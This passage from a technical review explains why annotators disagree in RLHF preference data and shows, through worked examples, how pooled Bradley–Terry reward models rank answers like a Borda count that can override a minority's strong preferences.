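| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described such a server, and the other imitated its command line.

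Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the answers and did not have annotators judge the same pairs again. They therefore could not check whether those preferences were stable, and a person may favour a long answer in the morning and a short one in the afternoon.

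Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when people are divided over them. The Bradley–Terry loss encourages this when a pair has many labels that are evenly split, but for a new pair the model has to predict from the text that people would disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap in scores was smaller for strongly divided pairs than for pairs people agreed on, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and models trained on every individual label scored 0.44 and 0.49, so the gap was no better than guessing at identifying disagreement. Reward models that also predicted the spread of people's judgements scored between 0.58 and 0.65, with similar accuracy on the choices themselves.

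Zhang and colleagues tested a language model as a judge on MultiPref and found that it picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed about a pair of answers (74% of the time) as when they agreed (73%). When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the model chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and called the rest ties.

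### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in PRISM and in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts chosen to elicit disagreement. Both datasets contain ratings from 0 to 100 instead of choices between answers, so someone could rate an answer 87 once and 54 another time and still prefer it to the same rival both times.

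Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found that 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Some of these differences were legitimate. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical answers, and only 44 also came from the same model. The researchers classed 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. The non-attitudes included one participant's ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". The researchers based the classification on their own judgement of whether the content gave anyone a reason to prefer anything. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, they cannot say how often people contradict themselves on identical items.

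Averaging ratings across annotators can cancel out the effects of rewording a question, but it doesn't always. PluriHarms contains two similar questions about reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws. For 22% of annotators, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49 because the individual differences cancelled out. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65, and adding annotators would not have closed that gap. However, a single researcher judged the requests equivalent, and others might reasonably find one more alarming.

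To compare annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and computed for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same number of that annotator's ratings

The ratio is well below 1 when an annotator rates prompts on the same theme alike, and near 1 when the theme makes no difference to the ratings. A higher ratio doesn't always indicate inconsistency, because an annotator who carefully separates mild from severe prompts about self-harm will have a higher ratio than one who gives them all 100.

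The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. To measure the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. But their appendix reports 17 flipped labels when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Unless the analysis covered fewer than 150 prompts, filtering therefore flipped about 11% of labels (17 of 150), and only the two counts together come to nearly 19%. The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts, fewer of which are borderline.

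Flipping a label does not necessarily correct it. The consistent annotators were also stricter, so filtering by consistency replaces a mixed group's view of harm with a stricter group's. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding low-confidence labels made their reward model less accurate and that excluding annotators who often disagreed with the researchers did not help.

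### Whether some groups are noisier

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the personal traits of 97 PluriHarms annotators explained almost none of the variation in their inconsistency ratios. The traits tested were race, gender, sexuality, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxicity and three psychological factors. The clearest hint of an effect was a ratio 0.04 higher among women, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The ratio varied much more by subject, with over four times as much variance between themes as between annotators. These results count against the explanation that a reward model predicts one group's choices poorly because that group chooses too erratically for any model to do better.

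Traits do affect what people consider harmful. *PluriHarms* reports that education and experience of toxicity, in combination with the content of the prompt, help explain disagreement about harm. The two findings are compatible, because a trait can shift someone's ratings up or down without making them less consistent, as we would expect if people held stable but different values. A large gap in a reward model's accuracy between groups is therefore more likely to come from the model missing what a group wants than from members of that group answering carelessly. The study had 97 annotators and an imperfect measure, so it can't exclude small differences in consistency, and it covers only judgements of harm.

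### Hidden consensus

People can also choose differently without disagreeing about what is acceptable. A model asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably answer 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Two annotators may accept both dates. If a comparison forces each to pick one and they pick differently, they will appear to disagree when they don't. If they pick the same date, the other will appear worse than either of them thinks it is.

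Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Hidden Consensus* that forced choices can make people seem to agree on a single answer. They had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects, with three participants per prompt. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. In 70% of cases, they accepted more than one. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority, and on 21.5%, at least two were acceptable to all three.

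The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. Random acceptance would produce unanimity about 18% of the time. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that they agree on which ones. It also had no forced-choice group, so it cannot show how many recorded conflicts are between people who actually agree.

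In the 80/20 example, members of group B lose little on a disputed prompt if they would also accept group A's answer, but a forced choice does not record whether they would.

### Annotators' fatigue and distress

The same annotator may also judge differently when tired or upset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to audit for such effects in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They focus mainly on distress, and hypothesise that annotators under prolonged strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The paper includes calculations with made-up values and a plan for a pilot study, but no data on annotators or models.

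If a fraction f of labels comes from annotators in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing an answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f·δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which the reward model fits with a reward gap of 0.12 between the two answers. Policy training with β = 0.1 would turn this gap into odds of about 3.3 to 1 in favor of that answer. More labels would not remove the bias, because the altered state shifts the average label.

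Nobody knows whether the real values of f and δ are close to these. The evidence of strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people comparing chatbot answers. Their pilot would measure emotional language in three versions of one open model, and they acknowledge that it could not show that annotators' state caused anything. A developer could test the idea more directly by repeating items early and late in a shift. Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar check over a longer period. They included the same type of comparison in most batches and found that annotators' preferences stayed roughly constant, but the task involved summaries of Reddit posts, which is unlikely to distress many people.

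### When to average disagreement away

Repeated items make it possible to separate inconsistency within people from differences between them. Suppose annotator i chooses the first of two answers with probability pᵢ, and the average across annotators is p̄. Someone who judges the pair twice makes the same choice both times with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)². Two different annotators agree with probability p̄² + (1 − p̄)². Averaging the first expression over annotators and subtracting the second gives

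agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 · Var(pᵢ)

If the difference is zero, everyone has the same chance of choosing each answer, and averaging loses no information about who wants what. On a disputed prompt in the 80/20 example, the difference is 100% − 68% = 32 points, and averaging would hide it.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. By their estimate, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

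The test cannot distinguish different values from different readings of the guidelines, since people can apply their own reading consistently. Developers can clarify the guidelines and repeat the test. If the disagreement disappears, it came from the guidelines. If people still repeat their own choices and still disagree with one another, developers should keep the disagreement in the data and record who made each choice.

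When a person's repeated judgments disagree, averaging them is justified only if the inconsistency doesn't lean one way. If the wording of a question or the strain of the work pushes everyone the same way, developers have to change the question or the working conditions. For greetings and other items where people have no reason to prefer either answer, developers can offer a "no preference" option. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in more widely used RLHF datasets the same person rarely judges the same answer twice, so outsiders can't check whether people's judgments are consistent in most of the data that researchers share.

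## How the answers on offer limit what people can express

An annotator can record a preference only if one candidate answer satisfies it better than another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular reply saying that healing takes time. Developers usually sample candidate answers from a language model. If that model nearly always writes secular condolences, a religious annotator has to choose between two of them. She picks the warmer one, and the data don't show that she wanted a reply that drew on her faith.

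The Bradley–Terry loss shows why hiring more annotators would not help. Let s(x, y) measure how religious an answer is, and add some multiple c of it to the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c · s(x, y)

If the two answers in every comparison are equally secular, adding a bonus or penalty for religious content to the reward model changes both scores by the same amount. The difference between the scores stays the same, and so does the loss. The data therefore fit a population that longs for religious consolation (a large bonus) and one that resents it (a penalty) equally well. The reward model will still score a religious reply, but the score comes from the model's starting point and from whatever it generalises from other features.

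Suppose that group B, the minority in the 80/20 example, wants religious replies, but the annotators see only pairs of secular ones, and both groups prefer the warmer reply in each pair. The annotators match the users and the reward model predicts everyone's choices correctly, so the procedure passes the tests of coverage and accuracy. Only the test of benefit can reveal B's loss, and only if the best policy for B is allowed to include answers that no annotator saw.

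### What people chose and what models wrote

To find out how often this happens, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" or a request for productivity tips, and chose one of four short answers to each. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, wrote all four. One was its default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for answers reflecting different values, then picked one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced answer.

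About 70% of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, individual choice). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions). A choice scored 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, 0.5 if balanced, and 1 if secular-rational or self-expressive. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices on it.

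They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, which answered freely, and had GPT-4o judge which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expressive side, while people's scores were spread over all four combinations of values. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some leaned the other way in Hindi.

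People's scores were distributed similarly in all five countries. The researchers think this is because everyday prompts rarely touch on subjects that divide countries, such as abortion or national pride. If they are right, hiring annotators from more countries will not solve the problem, because each country already has people with all these preferences and the candidate answers would still be too similar to reveal them.

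### How much the 41% shows

The 41% figure excludes every choice of the default answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues left these choices out because the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive itself, so participants often had two answers of that kind to choose from. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four answers. The remaining choices centred on the balanced answer, so at most about half of them can have gone to traditional and survival-oriented answers. That is at most roughly a fifth of all American choices and a third of Indian ones, which is a substantial minority but much smaller than the 59% that the headline figure seems to leave out.

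The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each participant judged about seven on each, and a typical American had about three of those left. An average of three choices varies a lot by chance. If everyone had picked at random among the three remaining answers, about 63% of people would have scored at or above the midpoint on one dimension, and about 40% on both. Nearly all the models scored above the midpoint, so the cut-off was probably close to it, which would make the 41% about what random picking would produce. The models' scores averaged many more answers, which by itself would make the models look more alike than the people.

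Participants favoured the default answer, so they were not choosing at random among all four. But the spread of scores cannot show that individuals hold stable and different values. To test this, researchers would need to check whether people who chose traditional answers on half the prompts also tended to choose them on the other half.

There is better evidence that the models' answers are alike. GPT-4o's judgements matched the researchers' own labels for 80–84% of answers on the traditional dimension and 88–91% on the survival dimension, depending on the language. Random errors would pull the models' scores towards the midpoint, so they cannot explain a consistent lean, but a systematic bias could. Answer length could cause such a bias, because the balanced answers were two or three sentences long, while the models wrote at their usual length, and a longer answer has more room to mention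 inclusion or autonomy. But the similarity is also visible without relying on GPT-4o's judgements. When the researchers sampled four answers from GPT-4o to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

### Why more random sampling does not help

Developers usually show annotators at most four candidate answers. On average across the 21 models, a set of four independently sampled answers contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a developer would need to sample about 17 answers for a 50% chance of getting at least one.

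Raising the temperature is the usual way to make a model's answers more varied. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature sets how strictly it keeps to the most probable ones. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to its own probabilities. There are many ways to word a secular condolence, so most of the added randomness only changes the wording of the same reply. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the number of values the answers covered. Temperatures well above 1 would make rare kinds of reply more likely, but also produce more garbled text.

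Instead, the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without specifying which values. The average share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers before but seldom did so unprompted. A model that writes all four answers together can take the earlier ones into account and avoid repeating them, which it can't do when each answer is sampled independently. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. When GPT-4o answered the procrastinating user this way, it suggested in one answer starting the task for just five minutes and wrote in another that life is not all about productivity.

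Four answers produced in this way show a range of views but not how many people hold each. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between the goals of covering the range of views that people support ("Overton pluralism") and reproducing how common each view is ("distributional pluralism"). Candidate answers need only cover the range, since the annotators' choices show how common each view is. But 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer, and what counts as diverse depends on the model, so a view it has not learned will still be missing.

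### Whether varied candidates improve training

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how the choice of candidate answers affects training, using the opening prompts that Kirk and colleagues collected for PRISM. They compared three sets of candidates: four answers sampled independently from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four answers that Llama generated together to represent diverse values. GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, chose whichever candidate best expressed a target value. When candidates tied, the researchers picked one arbitrarily, so a set of near-identical answers produced a nearly random label.

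They then trained two Llama models in four ways: by showing the model ten chosen answers as examples in its prompt, by fine-tuning it to imitate the chosen answers, by DPO, and by a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The judge compared each trained model's answers to new prompts with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means that training did not make the target value any more prominent. DPO on the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gave these win rates:

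| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Diverse candidates gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was the small model given examples of survival-oriented answers, which did better with the original PRISM answers. Even secular-rational and self-expressive values, which most ordinary answers already expressed, were easier to learn from diverse candidates. When every answer in a comparison is secular, a person's choice doesn't show whether they like or dislike secular answers.

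Zhang, Milli and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they describe training on the ordinary candidates as a failure. With PRISM's original answers, the three methods that change the model's weights reached win rates of 60–65% for survival values. Some of the GRPO comparisons are also uneven. Models trained on ordinary candidates tended to collapse, in some cases answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often gave them a stronger KL penalty. Where the penalty was the same, diverse candidates still did better. For traditional values in the small model, they produced a win rate of 83%, against 51% with independent answers from one model.

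The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can learn a consistent preference, because the judge's errors affect both steps alike. On 120 comparisons from PRISM, the judge's accuracy was 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival one. But the win rate measures only how strongly an answer expresses a value. A model that added religious moralizing to every answer would score well on traditional values, but few people would want to use it. The researchers regard their positive result as weaker than their negative one. If a model cannot learn two of the broadest differences in human values from ordinary candidates, it will probably miss finer ones too, but success on these two dimensions does not show that diverse candidates would help with others.

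Every simulated annotator in a training run also wanted the same thing. When data is pooled from people who want different things, more varied candidates can reveal a minority's preference but also let the majority outvote it. In the 80/20 example, the reward model would score the religious reply lower, whereas before the data contained no evidence either way. Group B may then be less likely to get the reply it wants, although developers can at least see that people disagree.

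Some obstacles remain even when the data is separated by population. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a dataset for aligning models with the values of different countries, reports that country-specific DPO brought models closer to their target countries but preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' value profiles.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used their sampling method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. On the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among four answers, three written to be diverse and one default. On later turns, all four were written to be diverse. Annotators had instructions to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

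At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how divided people are over a choice and test different rules for combining their votes. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which gives researchers more data for modelling individuals. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons, which can show whether someone chose a religious condolence for its faith or its warmth.

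The dataset also has gaps. The researchers wrote the shared prompts with Llama's help and told it to avoid politics, human rights, and mental and emotional health, so these prompts omit many of the subjects where values matter most, probably including grief. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but the dataset was not designed to have ten people judge those prompts. All annotators needed some English to read the instructions, and many over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers released subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education.

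The most direct test so far of individual differences in the data found little. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward with one part shared by everyone and another specific to each person. They used 200 annotators from the English part of the data, with a median of 225 pairs of answers each. Both parts of the reward used an existing reward model's internal representation of the answers. Training on the data raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 64% to 67%, but removing the individual parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The individual parts didn't improve accuracy for people with more than 200 pairs either.

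The method can detect individual preferences in some conditions. In artificial data with known differences between people, a person's own fitted preferences predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than someone else's did. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real preferences may be weaker or take a form their method misses. The representation might also omit features on which people differ, since it comes from a model trained to give every answer a single score. Still, if stable differences in values strongly influenced everyday choices, some improvement should have appeared in a dataset designed to reveal them. The result gives some support to pooling for prompts like these. It is also another reason not to read the survey's 41% as the share of people whom models serve badly.

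### What people say when they can answer freely

Even when people choose among four varied answers, their choice cannot show that they wanted something none of the answers offers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues quote a PRISM participant who complained that the model had not asked any questions, since "a conversation is a back and forth". If none of the answers includes a question, the participant cannot express that complaint by choosing one of them.

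Open-ended questions can let people express preferences that the answers on offer don't cover. Before their main survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe a better answer if none suited them, and they also wrote their own ideal answers to four prompts. These responses helped the researchers decide which value dimensions to use.

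Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found many conditional preferences in the written answers from PRISM. One person wanted a model that never sounded human unless asked to. Others accepted guardrails if users could override them after a warning, or wanted the model to behave differently with children. Human-like behaviour came up in 15% of answers. Of the people who mentioned it, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Someone who wants a warm tone for personal problems and a neutral one for work is neither simply for nor against human-like behaviour.

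Comparisons can capture some of these conditions, though Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue otherwise. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can learn that people like a human tone when the user has asked for one, if the data contain prompts with and without that request and candidate answers in both tones. It cannot learn a condition that depends on something outside the prompt, such as an unstated age. A choice between a refusal and a full answer also cannot show that the annotator wanted a warning followed by the full answer.

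Comparisons also miss qualities that people want but cannot detect. About 18% of participants asked for caution or careful thought, often meaning that a model should admit when it does not know. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but these choices would train a reward model to favour the less accurate answer, even if the participants care about accuracy.

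Free-text answers have weaknesses too. Participants' answers averaged about 40 words, and the question prompted them to say how a model should adapt to different contexts, which probably made conditional wishes more common. Participants also did not have to weigh one wish against another, so someone who asks for honest uncertainty may still prefer a confident reply when shown both. Developers can test this by turning the wishes people describe into candidate answers, such as a clarifying question or an admission of ignorance, and counting how many annotators choose them.

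## What one reward model learns when people disagree

Even if the annotators resemble the users, hold stable preferences and see varied candidate answers, a developer still has to combine their choices. Developers rarely pick a rule for this. They fit one score to each answer by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which combines the choices as a side effect. When people disagree, the scores rank the answers as a well-known voting rule would.

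### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It may be who the annotator is, which instructions she was following, the day of the week or a lapse of attention. They write the utility of an answer a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. An annotator in context z chooses a over b if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), and tosses a coin if the two are equal. The reward model never receives z, so however many comparisons a developer collects, they reveal only

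p(a, b) = the probability that an annotator in a randomly drawn context z chooses a over b

The definition of hidden context does not distinguish between two people with opposite tastes and one person who keeps changing her mind. It also includes harmless cases. Even the Bradley–Terry model has hidden context, because it describes people who add an independent random amount to each answer's utility whenever they choose. Whether hidden context distorts the ranking depends on how the loss combines the contexts.

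### From the loss to the Borda count

Suppose that a developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt, shows every pair of answers equally often, and uses a reward model that can give each answer any score. When annotators compare a with b, a share p(a, b) of them pull a's score up with force 1 − σ(r(a) − r(b)), the probability that the model gives to b, and the rest pull it down with force σ(r(a) − r(b)). The net pull on a is

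p(a, b) − σ(r(a) − r(b))

which is the observed share choosing a minus the predicted share. At the minimum of the loss, the net pulls on a from all its rivals add up to zero. So for every answer a,

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

Both sums can include a itself, which adds ½ to each side. The fitted model therefore only has to get each answer's total right, and it can be wrong about any particular pair.

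Dividing the right-hand side by the number of answers, n, gives the answer's Borda count:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers. The name comes from an election rule in which voters give each candidate one point for every rival they rank below that candidate.

The scores and the Borda counts rank answers in the same order. To see why, define G(t) = Σ_b σ(t − r(b)), which is the same function for every answer and increases with t. By the condition above, G(r(a)) = n · BC(a), so the answer with the higher Borda count must also have the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this still holds when developers add a penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite when everyone agrees. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to annotators who choose noisily and to the reward implicit in DPO.

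A real reward model cannot set every score freely, because it is a neural network that uses the same parameters for all answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) studies a more restricted case, in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. If a model chooses between two answers with the fitted probabilities, and users send the same mix of queries as in training, then on average it benefits each person exactly as much as a lottery that picks a random annotator for each query and copies that annotator's choice. In this setting too, the fitted model depends only on how many people choose each answer, so two populations with the same choice shares produce the same model even if one of them cares far more about the outcome.

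### How pooling flattens strong preferences

The Borda count averages over people and over rival answers, and the order of averaging makes no difference. Averaging over the answers first gives an identity that Siththaranjan and colleagues use to compare the Borda count with average utility:

BC(a) = average over z of F_z(u(a, z))

F_z(v) is the share of answers that someone in context z values below v, with ties counting half. Average utility has the same form without F_z:

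ū(a) = average over z of u(a, z)

Each person thus contributes the answer's position in their own ranking instead of its utility to them. This position lies between 0 and 1, no matter how much the person gains or loses. If someone's utilities follow roughly a normal distribution, F_z is an S-shaped curve, nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. Moving from a mediocre answer to a good one therefore raises the person's contribution much more than moving from a very good answer to a life-changing one.

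Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the cost with an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that these students make up 80% of users and lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant. The other 20% gain 20 units, because the grant decides whether they can afford college. The average effect of mentioning it is

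0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

But only 20% of students choose the answer that mentions the grant, so its score relative to the other answer is

log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39

The reward model learns to score the answer without the grant higher. It would learn the same gap in scores if the low-income students gained 2 units, in which case the average effect would be −0.4 and leaving the grant out would be right. If they gained more than 4 units, the average would be positive, but the comparisons would be the same. A better loss function would not solve this, because no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons.

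Flattening differences in intensity can also protect people. If an accurate sentence about vaccines benefits 99% of users by 5 units each, but the other 1% hate it so much that they lose 1,000 each, the average effect is about −5, so a policy that maximised average utility would drop the sentence. The Borda count keeps it because the 1% can only rank it last, however much they hate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count is a good guide when a few people have, or claim to have, very intense feelings, but it can miss a minority's real and urgent need.

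### Why noisy choices do not solve the problem

The students in the grant example always choose the answer that is better for them. If people instead choose noisily, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their choices carry some information about intensity, because someone with a strong preference picks their favourite more reliably than someone with a weak one. But once people pick their favourite almost every time, a stronger preference barely changes their choices. Under this model, 27% of the high-income students and practically all of the low-income ones would pick the answer with the grant, or 42% of all students. Raising the low-income students' gain from 20 to 2,000 would leave the total at 42%.

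The learned sign can be wrong even when nobody's preference is extreme. Suppose that 70% of people have a utility difference of −1 between two answers and 30% have a difference of +4. The average is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = +0.5, so the first answer is better on average. The share who choose it is

0.7 × σ(−1) + 0.3 × σ(4) = 0.7 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 0.982 ≈ 0.48

The fitted gap is log(0.48/0.52), or about −0.07, so the reward model slightly prefers the wrong answer.

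Shirali and colleagues give an approximation that shows where the missing votes went. Write Δ for one person's difference in utility and Δ̄ for its average across people. Then

pooled share ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ)

Here σ″ measures the curvature of the logistic curve, and it is negative when Δ̄ is positive. If everyone had a difference of +0.5, 62% would choose the first answer. The variance in this example is 5.25, so the second term subtracts about 15 points, giving 47%, which is close to the true figure. Fitting one shared reward amounts to ignoring the variance term, which is safe only if people nearly agree or their differences are small enough for the curve to be almost straight.

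As a result, more careful annotators can make the pooled ranking worse. If everyone in the last example chose half as sharply (κ = 0.5), the first answer would win 53% of comparisons and the reward model would learn the right sign. If everyone chose without any noise, it would win only 30%. Shirali and colleagues report the same effect in an example with three answers, where halving the sharpness reverses the order in which DPO ranks the top two. Hiring more reliable annotators removes random errors from the labels, but it also removes some of the evidence about how much people care.

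### When pooling does no harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling sometimes ranks answers exactly as average utility would. Split each utility into the average and a personal deviation:

u(a, z) = ū(a) + ε(a, z)

Pooling ranks the answers correctly if the deviations are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. A mild technical condition also rules out gaps in that distribution, so a small advantage in average utility always wins some extra votes.

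People prefer a to c when ε(c, z) − ε(a, z) is smaller than ū(a) − ū(c). Under the condition, this difference of deviations has the same distribution for every pair, so the share of people who prefer a to c depends only on ū(a) − ū(c), the difference between the two averages. An answer with a higher average therefore does at least as well against every alternative as an answer with a lower one, and its Borda count is higher.

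Some real disagreement plausibly comes close to this. Misreadings and misclicks can affect any answer. So can small personal reactions to a phrase or an example, when a person's reaction to one answer is unrelated to their reaction to the next. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that suggests dinner recipes. Each recipe has a basic appeal that everyone shares, and each person adds an independent bonus for their own taste. If the bonuses follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the pooled choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the reward model recovers the basic appeal of every recipe. Some people also rate everything more generously than others, which strictly breaks the condition but does no harm, since the generosity cancels when they compare two answers.

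The condition fails if people disagree more about some answers than others. Students disagree about an answer that mentions the grant but not about one that leaves it out. A subtle factual error divides the few annotators who know the subject from those who don't notice it. A refusal may strike some people as responsible and others as insulting, while a plain answer to a harmless question bothers nobody. In each case, a minority may have much more at stake than the majority.

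It also fails if a person's tastes apply to many answers. Length and layout were the most common likely causes of disagreement in the chatbot data that Zhang and colleagues examined, and someone who likes one long answer will tend to like others. If tastes for length are balanced around the average, the majority still prefers the better answer in every pair. But a good answer that is very long wins by a smaller margin than its quality alone would give it, because many people dislike its length whatever it contains. Its Borda count moves towards the middle, and a worse answer of ordinary length can rank above it.

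Shirali and colleagues give a small example of how this favours compromise answers. A third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium-length ones. Pooling ranks the medium summary first, even though its average utility is 1 and that of both the short and the long summary is 1.33. Only 50.3% choose the medium summary when it is compared with either of the others, so the reward model would score all three almost equally.

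Wojtowicz and colleagues provide some evidence on how often a mild majority overrides a strong minority. They prove that a lottery over annotators can lose nearly all of the achievable average benefit if a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Pooled training becomes such a lottery when annotators choose without noise and each one's share of the labels is the same on every query. The researchers also estimated individual preferences in four datasets, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and the chatbot answers in Community Alignment. They report that the worst case did not generally arise in these data and that the loss in average benefit was limited.

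That favors pooling, but the method could easily miss the cases that matter most. It infers the intensity of preferences from choices, which hardly distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one. For Community Alignment, it also describes each answer by only 15 features, and the dataset's shared prompts avoid politics and mental health. Even so, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that some of the dataset's 2,387 annotators would have been better off with a model that chose between answers at random. This was true under both pooled training and the policy with the highest average utility, so replacing the Borda count with an average would not protect everyone.

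### How the sampled answers change the ranking

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. If developers show some of those answers more often than others, the average in the formula gives them more weight, so the choice of candidates affects the ranking even with unlimited data. In the following example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, three groups of people value three answers differently, and annotators see every pair equally often.

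| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

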